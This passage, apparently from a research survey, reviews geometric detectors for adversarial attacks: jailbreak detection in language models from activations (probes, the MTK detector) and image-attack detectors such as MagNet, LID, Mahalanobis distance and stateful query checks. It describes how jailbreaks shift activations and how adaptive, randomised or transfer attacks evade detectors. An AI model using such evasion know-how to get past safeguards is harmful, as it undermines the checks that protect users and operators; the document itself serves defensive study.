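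Gao and colleagues also shifted activations in random directions. Without a shift, the model resisted over 99% of harmful prompts, and it resisted fewer as the shifts grew. At the first layer, most of the drop came at shift lengths between 10 and 20. An attack may therefore not need a special direction if it moves the activation far enough, though such a large shift could also stop the model from giving sensible answers to any prompt.

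The group also compressed extreme activations towards the average in selected layers, leaving typical values almost unchanged. This blocked over 98% of attacks on average and reduced performance on general tasks by less than 2%. So extreme activations seem to help jailbreaks succeed, rather than merely accompany them.

Different jailbreaks may nevertheless depend on different features. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts for *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. On five models, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activation of a prompt's last token whether the attempt would succeed. When the training set included every type of attack, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

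The group then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred consistently well only on the Mistral model, which had the least safety training.

This result is evidence against a single "jailbreak direction", but weaker evidence against detecting attacks by their distance from benign prompts. Attacks can leave the benign region in many directions and still all end up far from it. A probe trained on one direction would miss the others, but a detector that models only benign prompts does not depend on the direction. The probes also had the harder task of distinguishing successful jailbreaks from failed ones, both of which may look abnormal.

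The activations of compliant replies and refusals are not cleanly separated either. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu added strings found by random mutation to harmful requests and compared the replies of a one-billion-parameter model. On average, compliant replies were about as close to refusals (a distance of 2.91) as to other compliant replies (2.98). A detector based on these distances ranked most compliant replies above most refusals, but it was only 88.3% accurate, and labelling every reply a refusal would be 94.2% accurate. The test set had only 14 compliant replies, so these figures are rough.

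### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try not to rely on any single layer or direction. They expect a benign prompt to stay near other benign prompts throughout the network. A jailbreak contains a harmful request, so it should start near harmful prompts and move towards benign ones as the rest of its text takes effect.

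Their detector, MTK, stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts at every layer. For a new prompt, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from that prompt at each layer and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten closest prompts are all benign, this average is 5.5. If 50 harmful prompts are closer than any benign one, it is at least 55.5. The average ranks across layers form the prompt's trajectory. An anomaly detector trained only on benign trajectories flags the new prompt if its trajectory looks unusual, so MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks.

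Zhang's group tested MTK on four models with ten attacks. Its average area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector rates a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random benign prompt, was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each model. MTK beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack.

MTK's results show no clear split between gradient-based attacks and the rest. Averaged over the four models, the AUROC was 0.96 for GCG and AutoDAN, 0.95 for PAIR, 0.92 for Andriushchenko's random search, and 0.91 for an attack that rewords requests persuasively. The gap between gibberish and fluent text, which is large for a perplexity filter, almost disappears.

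A detector with this AUROC can still make many errors at the low false-positive rates a busy service would need. The table shows the share of GCG attacks caught at several false-positive rates by MTK and by HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a "refusal" direction.

| False-positive rate | MTK | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% |
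| 10% | 95% | 88% |

If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, then among 100,000 prompts, MTK at the 1% setting would catch 74 of the 100 jailbreaks and wrongly flag 999 benign prompts, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. At the 0.1% setting, it would raise only about 100 false alarms but miss 81 of the jailbreaks. The paper reports a precision of 99% at both settings because its test set has equal numbers of benign prompts and jailbreaks.

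False alarms also depend on which benign prompts people send. Many detectors wrongly flag questions that only sound dangerous, such as one about a bomb-shaped cake. With thresholds set for 5% false positives on ordinary prompts, MTK flagged 2% of these questions, while two other detectors flagged 32% and 55%. But a quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts are questions of this kind, taken from the same benchmark as the test questions.

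Despite its name, MTK mainly detects resemblance to harmful requests rather than distance from a manifold, because it uses ranks, which discard the distances. If a string were so strange that it was equally far from all the reference prompts, benign and harmful prompts would be mixed at random in its ranking, and the ten nearest benign ones would have an average rank of about 11. That is much closer to the 5.5 of an ideal benign prompt than to the ranks of a prompt surrounded by harmful ones. Detecting resemblance to harmful requests would also explain why MTK does about equally well on readable and unreadable attacks.

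Detection therefore depends on the choice of reference prompts. With 200 prompts of each type instead of 800, the AUROC for GCG on Llama 2 fell from 0.93 to 0.77. The test jailbreaks also began as requests from AdvBench, a public collection that supplied a third of the harmful reference prompts. This overlap could have made detection easier, although harmful prompts from another collection gave similar results (0.82 to 0.93, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 with AdvBench alone).

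Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MTK assumes jailbreaks follow a different path from benign prompts. A future attack might keep its activations among benign ones at every layer and still get a harmful answer, though their attempts to build one mostly failed. They also doubt that rank is the best measure of closeness. Because the detector reads activations at every layer, only someone with access to the model's internals can run it.

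## How can distance from the manifold be used to detect an attack?

Most manifold-based detectors for images flag any input that scores above a threshold on a manifold proxy, a number that should rise as an input moves away from natural data. The defender calculates the proxy for a set of clean inputs and chooses a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. The perplexity filter for prompts works the same way, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of natural text through.

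The detector's false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. This is the only error rate that designers can set in advance using clean data, because the share of attacks the detector catches depends on what attackers do. Some detectors combine several proxies for distance, and their designers usually need examples of attacks to decide how much weight to give each proxy.

### Reconstruction error

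Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, train an autoencoder $\text{ae}$ on clean images only. It should copy natural images well and other images badly, so they use the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \|x - \text{ae}(x)\|_p$$

as the distance to the manifold. They set the threshold as low as they could without flagging more than a chosen share of 5,000 clean validation images. For MNIST this share was 0.1% for each of two detectors, and for CIFAR-10 it was 0.5%.

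An attack that changes the image only slightly adds little to the reconstruction error. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen therefore added a test that compares the classifier's probabilities for an image with its probabilities for the reconstruction. The two sets should be nearly the same for a natural image. For an attacked image, the autoencoder removes some of the perturbation, which can change the probabilities even if the picture hardly changes. Images that pass every test go to the classifier in their reconstructed form, which corrects some of the attacks that the detectors miss.

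Without MagNet, the CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified every image from Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack. With MagNet, the system either detected the attack or classified the reconstructed image correctly for 93.7% of these images, 83.0% of those from the $L_\infty$ version, and 77.5% of those from the $L_0$ version. Because these figures include correct classifications, they are not detection rates. The attacks were also not designed to evade MagNet. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8% with MagNet.

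The CIFAR-10 autoencoder probably did not learn a low-dimensional manifold. Its hidden layers hold as many numbers as the image, so it does not have to compress anything. Meng and Chen trained it to remove added noise, so its reconstruction error may mostly measure how noisy an image is.

### Likelihood under a generative model

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, use a generative model called PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives a probability for the whole image. To turn this into a score with a clear meaning, the group compare the image with the $N$ training images. If $T$ of them are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is

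$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

A new image has a p-value of 0.01 if only 499 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are equally or less probable. Flagging every image with a p-value below 0.05 should give a false-alarm rate of 5%, as long as new clean images rank like the training images, which was nearly true of the CIFAR-10 test images.

PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier, yet it gave clearly lower probabilities to images attacked at a budget of 8/255. The p-values were best at detecting attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM. They were less effective against Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it.

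Random noise within the same budget also made images improbable, although an ordinary classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right, compared with 92% of clean ones. A likelihood detector would therefore flag many harmless photographs taken with a poor camera. Song and colleagues also found that PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower an image's probability, but not changes that raise it.

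### Kernel density

The next three proxies measure distances inside the classifier. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, expect the deeper layers to flatten the manifold, which would make straight-line distances more meaningful there. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activation of the last hidden layer, and let $X_t$ be the training images of the class $t$ that the network predicts for $x$. The kernel density score is

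$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the score and one at $3\sigma$ adds only 0.0001, so the score is roughly a count of close neighbours. A low score means the image is far from natural members of the class it supposedly belongs to. The density has gaps between the training images if $\sigma$ is too small, and is nearly the same everywhere if $\sigma$ is too large.

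Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST images through iterated FGSM. The density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed around the step where the prediction changed. An image pushed far enough towards the wrong class can therefore end up with a normal density. To catch some of these cases, the group ran the network 50 times with random units switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. The outputs vary most near the decision boundary, so an image close to the wrong class's data and far from the boundary could still pass both tests.

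The two signals together gave an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, compared with 50% for guessing. The harmless inputs included noisy images as well as clean ones, which makes the test harder than using clean images alone.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise each class by the mean $\mu_c$ of its activations and use one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the classes. The score of an image with activation $f(x)$ is

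$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right),$$

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Suppose that the activations have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.5 from the class mean then adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second. The score is therefore most sensitive to steps off the manifold.

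The score treats each class as an ellipsoidal cloud and ignores curvature. If the activations of a class formed a ring, its empty centre would get the best possible score. Lee and colleagues defend the ellipsoidal assumption by showing that assigning each image to its nearest class by this distance is about as accurate as the network's own predictions.

The detector calculates a score for the image at every layer, after changing the image slightly in the direction that raises that score. This change helps separate normal images from abnormal ones. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images then weights each layer's score. At a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on a ResNet.

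### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density can miss differences in how a point's neighbours are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a normal point and an adversarial one that each have 50 nearby neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.5 at the normal point and 4.4 at the adversarial one.

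Like the two-nearest-neighbour method, LID uses the fact that a point's neighbours lie at more similar distances when there are more dimensions, but it gives a separate estimate for each point. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours in increasing order, the estimate is minus the inverse of the mean of $\log(r_i/r_k)$, or

$$\frac{-k}{\log(r_1/r_k) + \log(r_2/r_k) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)} .$$

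With $k = 4$ and distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their mean is −0.59, so the estimate is about 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the mean is −0.08 and the estimate is about 12.5. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but the second estimate is higher because the other distances are closer to 4.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality because an attack can use all the dimensions of ambient space, while natural data use only a few. The neighbours of an adversarial example also tend to come from more than one class, and together they span more dimensions than any one class does.

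Distance from the manifold can also raise the estimated dimension on its own, as it can for prompts far from every benign one. Suppose a point on the manifold has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and is moved off the manifold at a right angle by a height $h$. A neighbour at distance $s$ is now at distance $\sqrt{s^2+h^2}$. With $h = 4$, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.7, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to 5.9. It rises because the move adds most to the shortest distances, making all four more similar, although the manifold's dimension hasn't changed.

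But with $h = 0.1$, the estimate stays at 1.7. To change the estimate, the step has to be fairly long compared with the spacing between neighbours, and photographs are separated in pixel space by much more than the length of a typical perturbation. The signal should therefore appear only after the network has amplified the perturbation. This fits the group's results on CIFAR-10 with Carlini and Wagner's attack. LID began to separate attacked images from the rest only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and separated them best at the output.

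To save time, Ma's group look for neighbours in random batches of 100 clean images, with $k$ set to 20 or 30. They calculate LID at every layer and train a logistic regression to separate attacked images from clean images and from images with random noise of the same size. The table compares this detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 with that of the kernel density score in the same tests.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID |
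|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| Iterated attack, stopped at the first wrong answer | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| Iterated attack, 50 steps | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Attack on a few pixels | 85.8% | 95.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.4% | 98.9% |

Lee and colleagues later reported that LID caught 82.9% of Carlini-Wagner attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate in their CIFAR-10 tests, 13 percentage points less than their own detector caught.

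### Confident attacks land farther out

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds* (2018), Jha, Jang and colleagues approximated the manifold of the training images and measured how far attacked images were from it, mainly using PGD. The distance grew with the attack's confidence, meaning how strongly the model's output favored the wrong answer. They concluded that the attacks most likely to fool a model are also easier to detect.

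Meng and Chen found a similar pattern when they tested MagNet on CIFAR-10, raising the confidence setting $\kappa$ of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 0 to 100. As $\kappa$ rose, MagNet's detectors caught more of the attacks, but its reconstruction step corrected fewer of them. Neither worked at its best at intermediate settings, though MagNet still detected or corrected more than 80% of the images.

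A more confident error usually takes a larger change to the image. Most changes lead off the manifold, so a larger one lands farther from it, even if confident attacks don't favour off-manifold directions. Small, barely successful changes are therefore the hardest for a distance detector to catch, which agrees with the results for the two iterated attacks in the table above. Carlini and Wagner's attack is an exception, since LID detected it well even though it stops close to the boundary.

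### GeoDetect

Attackers who knew about these detectors soon evaded some of them. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) evaded kernel density on MNIST, and *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) evaded PixelCNN likelihood. But the proxies are still in use. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses LID and Mahalanobis distance as baselines, and *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to models that handle both images and text.

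GeoDetect works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which these models turn an image or a text. It scores each input by LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density or the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours (k-NN). LID and k-NN take their neighbours from a random batch of 64 or 128 clean inputs. LID uses several layers and needs a logistic regression trained on attacks, while the other scores use only the output of the image encoder and need one threshold.

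The group tested two versions of CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text, and two models called ALBEF and TCL, which also fuse the two embeddings into one. The tests used five image classification datasets and two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and replace one token of text. They targeted the image embedding, the fused embedding, or image and text together.

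The table shows the false-alarm rate on ImageNet when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the attacks. The CLIP model is the ResNet-50 version.

| Model and target of the attack | LID | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image embedding | 1.9% | 1.6% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| CLIP, image and text | 1.6% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 29.4% | 7.2% | 0.2% | 16.9% |
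| ALBEF, image and text | 20.1% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| ALBEF, fused embedding | 67.7% | 93.6% | 64.8% | 81.8% |

No score is best for every model. All four scores did much better on CIFAR-10, with false-alarm rates of about 3% or less on both models.

Detection works worst on attacks that target the fused embedding. Three of the scores use only the image embedding, which such an attack may barely change. On TCL with Flickr30k, k-NN had an AUROC of 33%, so it usually rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones. The high AUROCs elsewhere may be partly due to the choice of attacks, which push an embedding away from its original position. An attack that moved the embedding into the middle of another class could be harder to detect.

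Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why attacked embeddings should lie off the manifold. Assuming normal distributions, they derive the best attack on a clean embedding $z$ as

$$z' = \lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of clean embeddings. In a direction with variance $s$, this multiplies $z$ by $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$, which is always less than 1. The attack therefore shrinks the embedding least in the off-manifold directions, but it doesn't lengthen it in any direction, so it cannot move a point away from a flat manifold through the origin. A further theorem, that attacked embeddings are on average farther from random clean ones, assumes from the start that they lie well off the manifold.

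The measurements are better evidence. In CLIP, attacked embeddings had more of their squared length in directions where clean embeddings have very little. Keeping only the ten directions of highest variance also removed more from attacked embeddings than from clean ones.

For their own adaptive test, the group gave the attacker full access to the model and knowledge of the type of score, and added a term to the attack that rewards a low score. The attacker calculated the score with a different batch of clean inputs from the one the detector used. The table gives the AUROC on Flickr30k for attacks on the image embedding.

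| Model | k-NN, ordinary attack | k-NN, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 100% | 68% | 98% | 84% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 100% | 61% | 99% | 32% |
| ALBEF | 100% | 51% | 95% | 72% |
| TCL | 96% | 51% | 91% | 77% |

On COCO, k-NN fell to between 68% and 74%, while LID stayed between 84% and 95%. The group calls the detector robust, which is fair for LID on COCO, but k-NN did little better than guessing on two of the models, and LID did worse than guessing on one.

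A better attack might lower these figures further. When the adaptive attack targeted the fused embedding of ALBEF on Flickr30k, the AUROC of LID rose from 74% to 90%. The attack was meant to evade detection, so this rise means it was poorly optimised, and an attacker could do better by going back to the ordinary attack. The group also tried an attack that alternates between fooling the model and evading the detector, and they report that GeoDetect withstood it.

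### GradID

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) examines how the model would learn from an input rather than where the input lies. For an image $x$ with label $y$, it calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, usually only those of the last layer. FGSM and PGD instead use the gradient with respect to the pixels.

Some researchers expect the gradients from a set of attacked images to have lower intrinsic dimension than those from natural images. They reason that attacked images sit in narrow, steep regions of the loss surface, which restricts their gradients to fewer directions. Activations show the opposite pattern, with higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) for attacked images.

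One image has no intrinsic dimension, so the detector needs a reference set. In one experiment, this set contained 50 natural images. The detector estimates the dimension of the reference gradients, adds the gradient of the new image, and estimates the dimension again. It flags the image if the result falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for clean images.

The table shows the share of attacks that the detector caught. The COCO test used 4,952 photographs, each with a single label, and in both tests the group set aside 1,000 clean images to set the thresholds.

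| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 92.7% | 100% |
| COCO | 93.9% | 95.3% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 87.6% |

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, 85.4% of the detector's decisions were correct in tests with PGD and AutoAttack.

Razmjoo and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for CIFAR-10 or COCO, but their thresholds imply a rate of about 20%, the share of clean images that fall outside the 10th and 90th percentiles. They report far higher detection rates than those of ten other methods, but this comparison means little without each method's false-alarm rate, since any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more images.

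The method also relies on the true label. If $p$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes and $e_y$ is the list with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient for the last layer's weights is

$$(p - e_y)\,\phi(x)^{\top}.$$

The vector $p - e_y$ is close to zero when the model gives the true class a probability of 99%, and about 100 times as long when it gives 99% to a wrong class. The gradient therefore shows whether the model has made a mistake, but computing it requires the true label, and anyone who has that label can check the prediction without a detector. In the reported experiments, the average length of the gradients separated clean and attacked batches less well than their dimension did, so length may not explain the whole result. Using the predicted label instead would make the method usable in practice, but the reported detection rates might not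 hold.

The label is less of a problem in the group's other experiment, where several clients train a shared model by sending gradients computed on their own labelled data. The detector classifies a whole batch at once, and on SVHN it distinguished clean clients from attacking ones with over 95% accuracy. The group did not test adaptive attacks in either setting, which they list as a limitation.

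### Why most alarms may be false

As with MTK, a detector that does well on a balanced test set can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs are attacks, and the detector catches a share $r$ of them with a false-alarm rate of $f$, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 5% of clean inputs. A million inputs then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are real attacks.

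The table applies the same calculation to published results, again with one attack in 10,000 inputs.

| Detector | Attack and data | Detection | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 5% | 0.2% |
| GeoDetect with k-NN | Image embedding of CLIP, ImageNet | 95% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| GradID | PGD, CIFAR-10 | 100% | about 20% | 0.05% |

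For half of its alarms to be real while catching 95% of attacks, a detector could flag only about one in 10,500 clean inputs. Most of these studies are too small to show whether a detector achieves this. In MagNet's validation set of 5,000 images, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.02%, about twice the allowed rate. Some of GeoDetect's false-alarm rates on CIFAR-10 are zero, but the test included only about 2,000 clean images. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.15% would still produce no false alarms in about one in 20 such tests, and only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

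The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm triggers. A rate of 5% may be low enough if the system just asks for a second photograph, but not if a person has to investigate each case.

Defenders can also pool the evidence from one sender, as GradID does with its batches. Suppose a detector flags 95% of adversarial examples and 5% of clean inputs. If false alarms are independent, the chance that it flags at least 10 out of 20 clean inputs is about one in 90 million, while an attacker who sends 20 adversarial examples will almost certainly have at least 10 flagged. But real false alarms are not independent. For example, an honest user with a noisy camera could set off a likelihood detector with nearly every picture.

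## Does a detector that catches one type of attack catch the others?

A detector built on one geometric signal should catch some attacks and miss others, because attacks stop in different places. A detector that measures distance from the manifold cannot catch an adversarial example that stays on it. One that measures closeness to the decision boundary should catch attacks that stop just across it, such as DeepFool, but not attacks that continue until the model assigns high confidence to the wrong class. Many detectors are instead trained on examples of attacks, and what they learn from one attack may not apply to another.

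### Closeness to the decision boundary

*Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) compared two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. BIM-A stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, so it usually ends well past the decision boundary.

Like GradID, their method uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. Near the boundary, a small change in the parameters can change the predicted class, so this gradient should be large. In a two-class network, if the predicted class is used as the label and the activations have the same size, GradID's last-layer formula gives a gradient about 50 times as large at the boundary as at a point where the network gives one class a probability of 99%.

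Dhaliwal and Shintre built a detector that uses the gradient's direction instead of its length. It measures the angles between an input's gradient and those of a fixed set of training examples. They trained it on five attacks and tested it on a sixth. The table shows how often each attack lengthened the gradient and how accurate the detector was on that attack when it was left out of training. The CIFAR results are for a network that distinguishes two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

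| Attack | Longer gradient, MNIST | Longer gradient, CIFAR | Accuracy when left out, MNIST | Accuracy when left out, CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 21% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| BIM-A | 98% | 93% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| BIM-B | 64% | 2% | 78.1% | 99.5% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 99% | 99% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 88% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

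Gradient length changes as the geometry predicts. On the CIFAR images, it rose for 93% of BIM-A's adversarial examples but only 2% of BIM-B's, although the two attacks differ only in when they stop. Gradient direction is a more general signal, but on MNIST, BIM-B was the hardest attack to detect when it was left out of training. Leaving out one attack is a mild test of whether a detector can catch new ones, because all six attacks use gradients, and FGSM and both versions of BIM are closely related.

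Random noise can also measure how close an input is to the boundary. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, define an input's persistence as the highest noise level $\sigma$ up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the input's label. If the boundary were flat at distance $a$, the share keeping the label would be $\Phi(a/\sigma)$, so the persistence would be about $1.9a$.

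For photographs of goldfinches and the VGG16 network, persistence averaged 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. For AlexNet, an older network, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049. When the group moved in a straight line from the original photograph to the adversarial example, persistence dropped abruptly at the boundary. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be about the same just before and just after the crossing. The group infer that the boundary curves so that the natural class takes up more of the nearby space, which makes adversarial examples lose their labels even more easily.

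In the smallest MNIST networks, by contrast, adversarial images had higher persistence than natural ones. In one single-layer network, persistence averaged 12.22 for adversarial images and 1.92 for natural ones. Fooling this network took such large changes that the attacked images ended up deep inside the wrong class. A noise test detects inputs near the decision boundary, so it can miss attacks that end far from it.

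### Combining manifold and boundary signals

In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues use both signals to protect a system that classifies network traffic as benign or malicious. An attacker might lengthen a connection to make malicious traffic pass as benign. But the intrusion still has to work, so the researchers expect the altered traffic to stay close to other malicious traffic.

For the manifold signal, a second model labels each input according to the known examples around it. If this model gives the class probabilities $p$ and the classifier gives $q$, the score is

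$$\|p\|_2 + \|q\|_2 - \|p+q\|_2 .$$

The score is 0 when the two models agree exactly, and 0.59 when each is certain of a different class. MANDA computes the boundary signal by repeatedly adding random noise to the input and measuring how much the classifier's output varies. A logistic regression trained on attacked and clean inputs combines the two scores.

MANDA's manifold score measures a conflict between two models rather than distance from the manifold. In principle, it could catch an adversarial example that lies exactly on the manifold of its true class, which no distance-based score could. The MANDA paper does not include tests on attacks confined to a learned manifold.

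The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate on NSL-KDD, a standard network-traffic dataset. The last row gives the results for the detector from Feinman's group, which combines kernel density with the neural network's uncertainty.

| Signal | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Boundary | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| Both (MANDA) | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
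| Density and uncertainty | 12.6% | 14.8% | 28.1% |

The boundary signal was strongest against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change. Its performance also depends heavily on the threshold, and at a 15% false-alarm rate it caught 98.6% of BIM attacks. Adding it to the manifold signal did not help at a 5% false-alarm rate, but it did help on CICIDS, a newer dataset with 12 kinds of intrusion. There, catching 95% of BIM attacks meant flagging 7.0% of clean traffic with both signals, compared with 9.4% with the manifold signal alone.

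Wang's group also raised the confidence of Carlini and Wagner's attack, widening the gap between the wrong and right classes from 10 to 80 percentage points. The boundary signal's AUROC fell, as predicted, but only slightly, from 93% to 90%, while the manifold signal's stayed at about 97%.

### A trail of similar queries

Search-based attacks also leave evidence in the queries that precede the adversarial example. HopSkipJump, for instance, sends the model many slightly different copies of one image to estimate the direction of the boundary, which few honest users would do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, proposed recording past queries and checking them for series of similar images.

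The detector described in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) stores a user's last $k$ queries. If the average distance from a new query to the stored ones falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and clears the stored queries, so it can report at most one attack in every $k+1$ queries. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises this reset because it leaves most of an attack's queries undetected, which helps a persistent attacker with several accounts.

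Blacklight, the detector from that paper, hashes each query into a fingerprint, and near-duplicate images have matching fingerprints. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that such defences have cut the success rate of leading search-based attacks to as low as 0%.

A more recent test shows how much detection depends on the attack. On ImageNet, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* found that Blacklight detected 100% of the runs of all but one competing attack, and 95% of the runs of that one. It detected none of the runs of the paper's own attack, which varies its queries randomly so that their fingerprints do not match.

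Honest users can also send similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. It also describes an alternative that counts each account's queries where the model's two highest class probabilities are nearly equal. The count is meant to reveal a search along the decision boundary without comparing the images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues more generally against comparing queries one pair at a time, since two harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar.

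A transfer attack leaves no such trail. *AdvQDet* (2024) explains that the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and then applies it to the target. All the trial and error can happen on the attacker's own computer, so the target may receive only one query. The same is true of a white-box attacker who has a copy of the model. An attacker who has to build the substitute by querying the target may still send runs of similar queries while doing so, but an attacker with a publicly available substitute can skip this step.

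Defenders can still examine the transferred images themselves. *USAD* (2026) applies a statistical test to batches of 50 attacked images and reports that the test still works when the attacker used a different network from the one that supplies the detector's features. An attacker who sends a single image would not give the defender a batch to test.

### Attack types against detection signals

The table compares each signal across the main types of attack. The figures for local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) are the CIFAR-10 results from Ma's group. "Untested" means none of these studies measured the combination.

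| Type of attack | Distance from the manifold | Closeness to the boundary | Similar queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, stops near the boundary | LID: AUROC of 82.5% (iterated attack) and 98.9% (Carlini-Wagner) | Noise test in MANDA: 71.0% of Carlini-Wagner attacks at 5% false alarms | No trail |
| Gradient-based, goes well past the boundary | LID: AUROC of 99.8% (50 steps) | Gradient length: rises for only 2% of BIM-B attacks on CIFAR and 64% on MNIST | No trail |
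| On-manifold | Fails on concentric spheres by construction; untested on images | Untested | Untested |
| Search-based | Untested | Untested | Blacklight: 95% to 100% of runs for most attacks, 0% for a randomised one |
| Transfer | Untested | Untested | No trail |

Almost all the evidence for the two geometric signals thus comes from gradient-based attacks. The prediction about on-manifold attacks follows from the definition of distance, but a real manifold proxy is imperfect and might respond to traces that a generative model leaves in its images. It might also miss attacks that are only slightly off the manifold.

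Flow is an unusual attack that shifts an image's pixels sideways by small amounts instead of changing their brightness. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests a detector for CLIP-style models on Flow, among other attacks. The detector compares an image with many general text prompts and learns which patterns of similarity indicate an attack. Across all nine combinations of dataset and model, its AUROC on Flow was above 99% when it was trained on Flow and between 90% and 97% when it was trained only on PGD. Flow images need not lie on the data manifold, but the result shows that a detector can generalise to a quite different kind of change, though it performs somewhat worse.

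### Training on some attacks and testing on others

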